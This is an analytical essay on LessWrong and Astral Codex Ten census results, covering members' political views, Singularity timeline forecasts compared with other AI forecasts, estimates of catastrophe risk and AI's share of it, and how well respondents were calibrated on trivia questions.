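The 2013 census allows only a rough test of influence. Ozy, who helped Alexander with the statistics, compared all the numerical answers with one another and listed every correlation that was very unlikely to be due to chance. The list had none between karma and views on abortion, immigration, taxes, the minimum wage or feminism, so users whose posts and comments were popular were not noticeably to the left or right of everyone else. But 40 reactionaries among 1,636 people could hardly affect such a correlation, and karma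 doesn't measure money or influence outside the forum.

LessWrong's rules make its politics hard to judge from its posts. When Madeven1335 (2020) asked other users *Where does this community lean politically?*, they voted the question down to −10. One reply explained that the site had a "soft ban" on talking about politics, but added that downvoting without an explanation was a bad way to enforce it. Another asked what it meant for a community to lean politically and who belonged to this one. Because the forum has little open political discussion, outsiders probably form their impressions from blogs, comment sections and social media, where the most political members write.

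Political labels can also hide opinions that critics care about. The best evidence is a question on "human biodiversity", a phrase that people on the far right and others use for the claim that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. In 2013, 2014 and 2022 the median answer was 3 out of 5, with quartiles of 2 and 4. So at least a quarter of those who answered were unfavourable and at least a quarter were favourable, even though no more than 5% in those years called themselves conservative or reactionary.

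The phrase "human biodiversity" is vague, and some people may have read it literally, as a statement that human beings vary. One reader also objected to including it among political opinions, because it concerns a fact that scientists could test. But respondents' answers were related to their other political views. In 2014, people who were favourable to human biodiversity tended to be less favourable to feminism (a correlation of −0.36) and to open immigration (−0.26). This question is a better guide to how common such views are than the number of reactionaries.

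Some respondents also choose rare labels as a joke. One in 2012 favoured fascism only if he could be the leader, and one in 2024 supported a monarchy only if they ruled it. Even sincere labels can mislead. A reader of the 2016 results noticed that neoreactionaries and fascists on the forum were pro-choice on average, and that the fascists were more pro-choice than the conservatives.

People with unpopular views may also hide them. Few could have done so by skipping the question, since 258 of the 279 respondents in 2024 chose a label. If the other 21 had all been conservatives or reactionaries, the right, excluding libertarians, would have made up 14% of the sample instead of 7%. It is harder to detect people who chose a milder label than their true one or who avoided the census.

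Alexander removed some political questions from the public ACX data, which protects his readers but means outside researchers have to ask him for the answers that would be most useful in this dispute.

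## When do they expect the Singularity?

The median respondent to the 2024 census expected the Singularity in 2040. Of the 201 people who gave a year, a quarter chose 2032 or earlier and a quarter chose 2060 or later. The census described the Singularity only as machines surpassing human intelligence and change becoming very rapid, and left the rest of the definition to respondents.

### What the question asks

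The census asks, "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" It tells people to assume the Singularity will happen at some point and to name the year it is equally likely to come before or after. Anyone who thinks the Singularity is too unlikely to assume can leave the question blank. The wording has hardly changed over the years, apart from the advice on when to leave the question blank.

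Because respondents name a year on the assumption that the Singularity will happen, their answers can suggest more confidence than they have. Suppose two people both write 2040. One is certain that the Singularity will happen eventually, so she gives it a 50% chance by 2040. The other gives it only a 40% chance of ever happening, so he gives it a 20% chance by 2040. The chance of a Singularity by the year someone names is always half the chance they give it of ever happening, and the census has no question about the latter.

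The results leave out people who think the Singularity will never come. In 2024, 262 people answered the next question on the form, about cryonics, so at least 61 people who were still filling in the census gave no usable year. That is 23% of the 262, compared with 22% in 2022 and 25% in 2023. A commenter on the 2024 draft objected that nobody could tell the sceptics from people who had forgotten the question or found it boring. Screwtape said he would ask sceptics to write "N/A", but his results post covers only the numerical answers. Even if all 61 were sceptics, counting their answers as later than every date given would only move the median to somewhere between 2040 and 2060.

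The vagueness of "Singularity" is harder to correct for. One respondent may mean the first AI that matches people at everything, and another a world that AI has changed beyond recognition, which could come decades later. Screwtape mentioned that some people in 2024 thought the Singularity had happened the year before.

### The dates since 2011

| Census | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | People who gave a year |
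|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2014 | – | – | 2150 | – |
| 2016 | after 2042 | after 2060 | 2150 | – |
| 2022 | 2035 | 2042.5 | 2060 | 135 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 | 397 |
| 2024 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 | 201 |

The limits for 2016 come from Screwtape's comparison with 2022. The 2016 first quartile was later than the 2022 median, and the 2016 median was later than the 2022 third quartile.

Screwtape was surprised that the third quartile had stayed at exactly 2150 for five consecutive surveys. He suspected a mistake in his calculation, but the old results posts he checked had the same figure. The likely reason is that people choose round numbers for distant dates. If 10% of respondents write exactly 2150, the third quartile will stay there as long as the share who give earlier dates is between 65% and 75%, so opinion could shift a good deal without changing it. The same may be true of 2040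 and 2060 in the recent censuses.

The mean is much less stable than the median. In 2024 the mean was the year 2677, but it fell to 2062 when Screwtape removed eight of the 201 answers, which were in the past or later than 3000. All three quartiles, including the median of 2040, stayed the same. Judging by the standard deviation, the largest answer was somewhere near the year 100,000, which would raise the mean by almost 500 years on its own.

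The mean answer in *2022 Survey Results* was the year 9476, almost entirely because one person answered 1,000,000. In 2023, six answers in the past pulled the mean down from 2071 to 2051. Those six averaged about the year 715, so some respondents had probably typed zero or a number of years from now instead of a calendar year.

Trimmed means are a poor substitute, because the result depends on where the organiser cuts. In 2023 Screwtape tried dropping every answer from 2500 onwards, but in 2024 he kept a cluster of answers at 2500. He warned both times that his choice was arbitrary. Removing every date in the past also excludes anyone who sincerely believes the Singularity has already happened.

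### Why the dates moved after 2016

Between the 2016 and 2022 censuses, the median predicted date moved more than 17 years earlier and the third quartile moved 90 years earlier. Screwtape attributes this to progress in AI. The 2017 paper on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go, and the release of ChatGPT both came during the gap in the surveys. He thinks someone in 2016 looking back over the previous five years would have seen few rapid public advances. By 2023, people had perhaps begun to think of the Singularity as something they might live to see rather than a problem for their grandchildren.

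The respondents had changed too. Fewer than half of the dates given in 2016 were 2060 or earlier, compared with about three quarters in 2022. For the change in respondents alone to explain this difference, people with early dates would have had to become more than three times as likely to take the census, relative to people with late ones.

Such a large change is possible, given how differently the two censuses recruited. Users who thought advanced AI was a century away may also have lost interest in LessWrong as it filled up with discussion of AI. In a question for the 2023 census, LessWrong's team described the site as having become "extremely heavy" in AI alignment content over the previous three years.

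Some people in these circles have changed their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is the best-documented case. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, a record of his and a colleague's predictions, his median forecast was about 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November and 2027 by the end of 2022. He wasn't forecasting exactly the same event each time, but a move of about twenty years within 2020 is too large for that to be the main reason.

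AI researchers outside the community were slower to change their forecasts. The research group AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. In the 2022 survey, which they answered before ChatGPT came out, the date was 2059. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023, it was 2047.

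The 2023 census also makes it less likely that the 2022 dates came from a small, unusual group of devotees. It had three times as many respondents, nearly two thirds of whom said they were new to the census, yet its quartiles were within three years of those from 2022.

Both explanations are probably right, and real changes of opinion probably account for a large part of the shift. An analyst could test this further by using the public files to look at the 92 people who, in 2023, had been in the community for more than ten years. If they predict dates as early as everyone else does, an influx of newcomers can't explain the shift, although the survey would still miss veterans who lost interest in AI.

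### Should the range have narrowed?

After 2022, the first quartile kept getting earlier while the third stayed at 2060, so the gap between them grew from 25 years to 27 and then 28. This also bothered Screwtape, who argued that forecasts of when something will happen should ideally converge as the date gets closer.

The widening looks greater when the forecasts are measured in years from the time people answered. In February 2023, the quartiles were about 12, 19 and 37 years away. In December 2024, they were about 7, 15 and 35 years away. The first quartile fell by around two fifths, while the third fell by about two years, roughly the time between the surveys.

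His rule doesn't hold for every kind of event, though. A forecaster might give the Singularity a 4% chance of arriving each year, regardless of how long she has already waited. The quartiles of her forecast are then about 7, 17 and 34 years away. If nothing happens for a year, they will still be 7, 17 and 34 years away, so each date becomes a year later and the range stays just as wide. A sensible forecaster's uncertainty does shrink on average, but that average includes the cases in which the event has already happened and no uncertainty remains.

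The census range measures disagreement between people, not how uncertain each person is. Each respondent gives only a midpoint, so everyone could become more certain of their own date without the dates getting closer together. News about AI may even drive the dates apart. When a new model does well, someone who thinks current methods will lead to the Singularity has reason to expect it sooner, while someone who thinks a different approach is necessary may see no reason to change their date.

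The 2022 and 2024 censuses both had small samples, so the three-year fall in the first quartile could be partly chance. They were also less than two years apart. For both reasons, the fact that the range of estimates did not narrow is weak evidence that respondents are reasoning badly.

### When will AI do expert work?

Before the 2023 census, a reader suggested that "the Singularity" was a poor way to ask about timelines, and proposed asking when AI would be able to do all the tasks of expert knowledge workers. Screwtape added a similar question, asking by what year AI would be able to do "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". The median of the 425 answers was 2030, with quartiles of 2026 and 2035.

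The question no longer included the word "all", and 31 people answered 2023 or earlier. Screwtape conceded that those who thought GPT models could already do such tasks had a point about the wording. Excluding those 31 answers moves the first quartile to 2027 but doesn't change the other two figures.

In the same census, the median date for AI that can do an expert's job is ten years earlier than the median for the Singularity, so many respondents evidently think of the Singularity as something more than that. They also disagree much more about when it will happen. The middle half of the answers spans 27 years for the Singularity and nine for expert work. Much of the range that puzzled Screwtape may therefore come from different ideas about what the Singularity is, or how long it will take to follow expert-level AI, rather than from disagreement over how fast AI is improving. He dropped the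 question about expert work from the shorter 2024 form, so the 2024 answers can't show whether the nine-year range has shrunk.

### How other forecasts compare

Other groups have forecast similar events, though none has used the census's wording. Around the time of the 2024 census, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI progress, asked its followers about high-level machine intelligence. The research group Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. The most recent forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

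| Forecasters | When they answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2059 |
| Machine-learning researchers | Late 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| LessWrong census | December 2023 | AI can do experts' intellectual tasks | 2030 |
| LessWrong census | December 2024 | Singularity | 2040 |
| AI Digest's followers | About the end of 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2030 |
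| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | About the start of 2028 |

Part of the gap between researchers' forecasts and the census's comes from how AI Impacts asked its question. It gave some researchers a probability and asked for the year, as the census does, and gave others a year and asked for the probability. In 2022 the first group's combined forecast pointed to a date 29 years away, and the second group's to one 46 years away. The first group is therefore the fairer comparison for the 2022 census. Its date of about 2051 is eight or nine years after the census median, instead of sixteen or seventeen.

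The gap widens again because high-level machine intelligence and the Singularity are different events. The median researcher in 2022 gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Allowing up to 30 years for that speed-up would put a Singularity well after 2051.

AI Digest's followers gave a date ten years earlier than census respondents did, even though they were forecasting a demanding event that seems to include physical work. They chose to take part, and most said they had professional or academic experience in AI, which probably explains some of the difference.

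Their shorter-term predictions give little help in deciding who is right, because people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As a group, they predicted AI performance well on several tests. For example, they predicted a score of 40% by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

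The AI Futures Project expects events much sooner. All the forecasters behind its November 2026 update think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The project's closest milestone to the census's Singularity is AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and the forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that it will arrive before 2028.

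Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times. But simpler extrapolations by Lifland's group, some of which use other data, also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

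This forecast and the census median are twelve years apart, but they were not based on the same evidence, because census respondents gave their dates in the winter of 2024 to 2025, almost two years before the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published in spring 2025, is closer in time to the census. In it, Alexander gave Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, as 2028. He put his own and the other team members' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team was therefore already close to the earliest quarter of census respondents, who had answered 2032 or earlier.

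The team's forecasts at first moved later. In April 2025, team member Eli Lifland's median for AI that outdoes top experts was 2031, and that November it was 2035. In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier. The larger change came three months later with the METR report. Even the unpublished answers to the 2025 census predate all three 2026 updates.

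## How likely do they think a global catastrophe is, and how much of that is AI?

The median respondent to the 2024 census gave a 30% chance that some catastrophe will kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Of the 236 people who answered, a quarter gave 10% or less and a quarter gave about 65% or more. The question covers every cause, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and AI, so the 30% is not an estimate of the risk from AI alone.

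The censuses of 2009, 2011, 2012, 2022, 2023 and 2024 included questions about catastrophe in general, but none included a question about the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

The question covers catastrophes from all causes, including AI, that kill more than 90% of humanity by 2100, so a consistent respondent can't give an AI catastrophe of that size a higher probability than all causes together. If Screwtape had asked about AI alone in 2024, the median should have been at most 30%.

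That ceiling applies only to disasters that fit the census's definition. The term "p(doom)" usually means the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. Many people who worry about AI would call it doom if an AI seized control in 2060 and left most people alive, but that wouldn't count as a catastrophe in the census. Human extinction in 2110 wouldn't count either. A respondent's p(doom) could therefore be higher than their answer to the catastrophe question.

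A commenter on the 2012 results raised a similar point about existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. A disaster might kill 95% of people but leave survivors who recover and settle the galaxy. Another might kill only 5% but make space settlement permanently impossible. Only the first would count as a catastrophe in the census, although the second could be worse by Bostrom's definition.

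### A question with the wrong heading

Until 2023, respondents gave the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. The statement in *2011 Survey Results* reads "Humanity will make it to 2100 without a catastrophe killing >90% of us", so a high number meant optimism. But the heading was first "P(xrisk)", short for the probability of existential risk, and later "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", both of which suggested that a high number meant pessimism. Screwtape pointed out the contradiction when he wrote up the 2023 census and labelled the 2024 question "fixed".

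The older answers give the chance of survival, so they have to be subtracted from 100 to compare them with the later estimates of risk. This also reverses the order of the quartiles. The 2023 quartiles of 30, 65 and 80 become 20, 35 and 70, which is close to the 10, 30 and 65 from the corrected question a year later.

| Census | Answers | Quartiles as published | Chance of catastrophe: first quartile | Median | Third quartile | Mean |
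|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | at most 166 | median 80 | – | 20% | – | 27% |
| 2011 | at most 1,090 | 50, 80, 90 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| 2012 | 1,095 | 55, 80, 90 | 10% | 20% | 45% | 29% |
| 2022 | 161 | 30, 70, 88 | 12% | 30% | 70% | 41% |
| 2023 | 493 | 30, 65, 80 | 20% | 35% | 70% | 42% |
| 2024 | 236 | 10, 30, 65 (already the chance of catastrophe) | 10% | 30% | 65% | 39% |

The published median of 70% means that the typical user gave a 70% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. *2022 Survey Results* gives the answers under a heading, without the question, so the figure is easy to misread as the chance that a catastrophe will happen.

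Respondents could make the same mistake. Someone who read only the heading and thought that a catastrophe had a 10% chance would have typed 10, which the subtraction turns into a 90% risk. But most people must have read the full question, because if everyone had answered from the heading alone, the median risk would have been 65% in 2023 and 30% a year later, and nothing suggests that opinion changed that much.

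A rough calculation gives an idea of how many people misread it. Let c be the true average chance of catastrophe in per cent, and m the share of respondents who answered the wrong way round. If the people who misread the question hold the same views on average as everyone else, the average after subtraction is

(1 − m) × c + m × (100 − c) = c + m × (100 − 2c).

The corrected 2024 question gives 38.7 for c, and the converted average for 2023 is 42.4. If opinion didn't change between the two censuses, m is the difference of 3.7 divided by 22.6, or 16%. With two samples of this size, though, random variation means the true share could be anything from zero to a third.

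Nobody can correct the individual answers, because an optimist who misread the question and a pessimist who read it properly could both have typed 10. The problem also affects any analysis that reuses the 2023 answers, such as Screwtape's comparison with a combined question on catastrophe and global warming.

The scoring may have confused the organisers too. In *Survey Results*, Alexander reported that people who thought aliens more likely were also more likely to think humanity would survive until 2100. Two years later he reported that people who saw a high existential risk were more likely to believe in aliens, and added that he had found the same result the previous time. These results are opposites, so he may have read the scale backwards in one of the two years.

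The same idea can explain both results, so the explanations people offered wouldn't have exposed a mistake. The economist Robin Hanson, who founded Overcoming Bias, argued that because we see no civilisations spreading through space, some "Great Filter" must stop nearly all lifeless matter from developing into one. In 2009 Alexander suggested that if no alien species exist, something may have killed them off, which would be a bad sign for us. A commenter in 2011 argued that if aliens exist but haven't colonised other star systems, the filter probably lies ahead of us, which would also be a bad sign.

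### Have respondents become more pessimistic?

The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 20% in each of the three early censuses in the table and between 30% and 35% in the three recent ones. The third quartile rose more, from 45% or 50% to between 65% and 70%.

Misreadings can't explain the increase. The average risk in 2024, when answers needed no conversion, was six to twelve percentage points higher than in the early years. Any misreadings in 2009, 2011 and 2012 would have raised those years' averages towards 50%, so the true increase may be larger than it looks.

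The increase is also more striking than the raw figures suggest, because the deadline is getting closer. As Screwtape observed, each year that passes leaves less time for something to go wrong before 2100. In late 2011 there were 88 years left, and a 20% chance over 88 years is the same as a constant risk of about 0.25% a year. At that rate, the chance over the 75 years remaining at the end of 2024 would have been 17%. The median answer of 30% implies about 0.48% a year, nearly twice as much. (Few respondents can really believe that the risk is the same every year, but the calculation puts the two censuses on an equal footing.)

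Part of the increase may come from a change in who takes the census. A commenter who analysed the 2011 responses combined karma, reading of the Sequences and time in the community into one measure of closeness to LessWrong. Respondents who were closer gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe. Recent censuses contain more such people. In 2024, 41% of respondents had read nearly all of the Sequences, up from 23% in 2011.

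The larger share of committed readers is unlikely to explain the whole increase by itself. The average risk estimate was about six percentage points higher in 2024 than in 2011, while the share of committed readers was 18 points higher. To account for the whole increase, committed readers' estimates would have to be about 35 points higher than everyone else's, a gap wider than the 25.5-point standard deviation of all answers in 2012. But people who take a little-advertised census could be unusual in ways that reading habits don't capture.

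AI improved quickly between the 2016 and 2022 censuses, but there was also a pandemic, and Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Any of these could have made people more pessimistic, and the census data can't be used to separate their effects.

The answers could also have changed because people expected AI sooner. In 2011 the median predicted date for the Singularity was 2080, only 20 years before the catastrophe question's deadline of 2100. By 2024 it was 2040. Suppose someone had always thought that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, but expected it in 2110. They would have given a low probability of catastrophe by 2100, then a high one once they expected AI in 2040, even though their opinion of how dangerous it is hadn't changed.

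Respondents also disagree more than they used to. The standard deviation of their answers was 25.5 points in 2012 and 31.1 in 2024. It would have been about 29 if people had picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random. The median of 30% doesn't reflect a consensus, because many respondents think a catastrophe is unlikely and many others think it is more likely than not.

### Which catastrophe did they think most likely?

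The nearest the census has come to asking about AI alone was in its early years, when Alexander asked people to choose the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity by 2100. These are the answers from 2011 and 2012, with percentages of everyone who took the census:

| Most likely catastrophe | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 194 (18%) | 272 (23%) |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 (17%) | 160 (14%) |
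| Nuclear war | 151 (14%) | 155 (13%) |
| Environmental collapse | 145 (13%) | 171 (14%) |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 (12%) | 137 (12%) |
| Natural pandemic | 89 (8%) | 99 (8%) |
| Nanotechnology | 46 (4%) | 49 (4%) |
| Asteroid | 46 (4%) | 43 (4%) |

"Unfriendly AI", the community's term for a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human welfare, came a close second in 2011 but was third in 2012, well behind engineered pandemics. In total, 26% of respondents chose a natural or engineered pandemic in 2011 and 31% did in 2012, about twice as many as chose AI.

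This surprised some users, because Yudkowsky, who wrote the Sequences, had spent years warning about AI. One commenter thought the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded to work on the problem. More than a third of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, yet only one in six put AI first. Another user replied that if five in six had put AI first, critics would have taken it as evidence of groupthink. After the 2012 census, a third user wondered whether the forum was spending too much time on AI and too little on pandemics.

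The commenter who compared members' views on survival also reported that more closely involved members were more likely to name AI in 2011. As with belief in many-worlds, this doesn't show whether the founding texts changed anyone's mind.

The votes don't show how much of the total risk respondents attributed to AI. If every respondent had given an engineered pandemic a 6% chance and AI a 5% chance, nobody would have voted for AI, even though everyone thought it nearly as dangerous as the pandemic. Someone who did vote for AI might have given it half of the total risk or only slightly more than each of the other seven options.

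The ranking also depends on how many deaths a question requires. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported what participants at an Oxford conference thought about disasters before 2100. They asked about each cause at three levels of severity, and these were the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
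| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The conference participants thought an engineered pandemic was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. A pandemic would probably leave some survivors, whereas a hostile superintelligence could find and kill them. In 2011 the census's threshold of 90% of humanity meant about 6.3 billion deaths, far more than a billion but still short of extinction. So LessWrong users could have voted for pandemics in 2011 and 2012 while thinking AI more likely to cause extinction.

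None of the three most recent published censuses repeated the question, so nobody knows whether AI would rank first today. It seems very likely, because much more of the forum is now about AI.

### Other signs of concern about AI

In 2023, 452 people rated whether the forum's heavy focus on AI alignment had been good for the world, on a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes). The median was 7, with quartiles of 5 and 8. That is modest approval, but it isn't purely a judgement about risk, because someone could think that AI is extremely dangerous and still believe that the discussion has made things worse by attracting people to the technology.

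Another question that year asked how far people agreed that "Claims that it's soon the end of the world are always hyperbolic and exaggerated." The median of the 407 answers was 2 out of 5, meaning disagreement, but the third quartile was 4, so at least a quarter of respondents agreed. People who think most such claims are wrong could still easily reject the statement because it says "always."

The ACX survey has asked about AI more directly. In 2025, 43% of readers said they were at least somewhat worried about extinction. This is the best evidence available on concern in the wider readership, but the question measures worry, not probability. A reader who gives extinction a 3% chance could reasonably be extremely worried because everyone would die, while another who gives it a 30% chance might worry very little because they can't do anything about it. The result also can't replace the missing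 census question, because the blog's readership is much broader than the forum's.

### What AI researchers expect

Some surveys outside the community do ask for a probability. The one closest to LessWrong in outlook is *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), by the AI-safety researcher Rob Bensinger. He sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). He received 44 responses.

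Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for this happening because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety, and 30% for it happening because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them intended. The second question is broader in one respect, because a system might go wrong even if researchers had done enough work, for instance if a company ignored their advice.

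Bensinger advised caution because people's views may have affected whether they replied, and because the summary figures leave out caveats that many respondents added. The effect of nonresponse could be large, since 73 of the people he contacted didn't answer. At least half of the 44 respondents answered 20% or more to the first question. If all the nonrespondents would have answered less than 20%, the share at or above that level could have been as low as 19% of the people he contacted.

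Machine-learning researchers in general give lower figures. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017), by Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, describes an early survey in which 355 researchers divided 100% between possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The median for the worst outcome was 5%, both then and when Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023.

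Different groups of respondents to the 2023 survey also answered three more direct questions. The median chance that AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%, and it was also 5% for the next 100 years. The median was higher, at 10%, for the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause that outcome.

Those answers can't all be right, because extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI and so can't be the more likely of the two. Random differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Mentioning a loss of control probably also brings a particular story to mind, which makes the outcome easier to imagine. In its *FAQ* on the surveys' methods, AI Impacts says it asks about several topics in more than one way because it has found that seemingly unimportant changes in wording affect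 the answers. It also keeps the questions almost identical from one survey to the next, so changes over time are more reliable than any single figure.

In 2025 Severin Field published a survey of 111 AI experts that helps to explain why they disagree about AI risk. It asked how familiar they were with safety arguments and how they reacted to them, and it mainly reports levels of agreement, not a median probability of extinction. Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

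Field's result could mean that learning the arguments convinces people, or that people who aren't worried see no reason to learn them. The link between the Sequences and fear of AI on LessWrong is ambiguous in much the same way.

### Why the figures don't share a scale

The medians look comparable when they are side by side, but the questions behind them differ in almost every respect:

| Respondents | Event | Deadline | Median |
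|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong census, 2024 | Over 90% of humanity dies, from any cause | 2100 | 30% |
| Oxford conference participants, 2008 | Superintelligent AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 5% |
| AI-risk researchers, 2021 | The future loses most of its potential value because of too little safety research | None | 20% |
| AI-risk researchers, 2021 | The future loses most of its potential value because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | None | 30% |
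| AI researchers, late 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe loss of human power | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | The same outcome, within a fixed period | 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | The same outcome, because humans can't control AI | None | 10% |

The census and Bensinger's second question both have a median of 30%, but they measure different things. The census includes nuclear war, pandemics and everything else that could kill more than 90% of humanity, which raises its figure relative to an estimate for AI alone. It leaves out disasters after 2100 and futures in which people survive under the control of an AI, which lowers its figure relative to an estimate like Bensinger's. Nobody has measured the size of either effect, so the equal medians don't show that forum users and AI-risk researchers agree.

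The figures also don't show that LessWrong users are six times as worried about AI as machine-learning researchers. The users' 30% is six times the researchers' 5%, but that comparison would work only if users attributed all of their 30% to AI. If they attributed a sixth of it to AI, their figure would also be 5%, though for a narrower set of disasters.

Even estimates that are all about AI can be hard to compare, because they may cover different events and periods. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* found Bensinger's figures notably higher than those of the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Toby Ord in a database of published estimates. But Carlsmith had considered only one type of AI disaster, and only before 2070, so his figure should be lower than one with no deadline even if he and Bensinger's respondents agreed about the risk.

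## Are respondents well calibrated?

Respondents seem to be slightly overconfident about facts. The best evidence comes from 2014, when 1,141 people expected to get an average of 4.8 out of ten general-knowledge questions right and got 4.4. The 2023 and 2024 results look much worse, but each census had only one such question.

A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 70% of the statements they call 70% likely should be true. Someone who knows very little can still be perfectly calibrated if they give their answers low probabilities. An expert who is right 90% of the time but always feels certain is overconfident.

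### Guessing a number, then judging the guess

The census usually tests calibration with a trivia question. Respondents estimate a number and then give the probability that their estimate is close enough. In 2011 Alexander asked when Newton published his *Principia* (1687) and counted answers within 15 years as correct.

One respondent had not heard of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, only the 20th-century work on logic with the same title. They reasoned that Newton lived after Galileo and before Gauss, guessed 1750 and gave themselves a 10% chance of being close enough. The guess was 63 years out, but the 10% was sensible, because the margin covers about 30 years and someone who can only place the book within a 300-year period has roughly one chance in ten of being right.

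In 2012 Alexander asked when Thomas Bayes was born. He was born in about 1701, and at least three quarters of the guesses were too late by nearly a decade or more. A commenter on *2012 Survey Results* noted that the average guesses in the two previous surveys had been roughly right. The commenter had remembered when Bayes's famous essay came out and assumed that Bayes was in his thirties at the time, and he suspected that others had done the same. The essay was actually published after Bayes's death, when Bayes would have been 62.

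Alexander grouped respondents by confidence to see how often each group was right. A reader who rechecked one of his early tables found that the groups overlapped, so an answer of exactly 5% could belong to either of two. The reader still found overconfidence, mostly among people who had answered between 55% and 85%. There were few such people, fewer than had answered between 15% and 25%.

### The ten questions of 2014

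In 2014 Alexander asked respondents ten short factual questions, such as the name of the largest bone in the body, and had them estimate the probability that each answer was correct. *2014 Survey Results* analyzes each question separately and calls respondents horrendously underconfident on the easy ones and horrendously overconfident on the hard ones. When asked to name the best-selling computer game (Minecraft), people who were 50% sure were right 13% of the time, and people who were certain were right 44% of the time. Veterans of the site did no better than newcomers.

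Other users objected that this method would produce the same pattern even if everyone were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 80% of the time, and someone predicts heads with 80% confidence before every toss. This person is perfectly calibrated, but will seem underconfident if an analyst looks only at the tosses that landed heads, where the prediction was always right, and overconfident if the analyst looks only at those that landed tails, where it was always wrong. Calling a question "easy" because most people got it right sorts the answers by outcome in much the same way.

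One user therefore combined all ten questions. He added up each person's ten probabilities to get the number of answers they expected to get right, then subtracted the number they actually got right. He left out people who had skipped questions or misunderstood the format, and he accepted common misspellings. The average gap among the remaining 1,141 people was 0.39 questions. It would have been 0.54 with Alexander's stricter marking.

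| Question in 2014 | Answer | Share who were right | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which Norse god was called the All-Father? | Odin | 87% | 75% |
| In which state was Obama born? | Hawaii | 82% | 71% |
| Which planet has the highest density? | Earth | 18% | 35% |
| What is the best-selling computer game? | Minecraft | 7% | 22% |
| All ten questions | – | 44% | 48% |

The questions about the planet and the computer game account for most of the gap. On the other eight questions, respondents expected an average of 4.22 correct answers and got 4.15. The answer to the computer game question, Minecraft, is also debatable, because the ranking depends on whether "computer game" includes games for consoles and phones. Another question, as printed in the results, asked who won the 1936 Nobel Prize for work in quantum physics. The official answer was Heisenberg, but he won the prize for 1932.

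The same user also checked whether people were right more often when they were more confident. He plotted all 11,410 answers, scored 100 if right and 0 if wrong, against stated confidence and fitted a straight line. The slope was 0.91, and perfect calibration would give a slope of 1. Given the averages in the table, the line implies that people who were 50% sure were right about 46% of the time, and people who were certain were right about 91% of the time.

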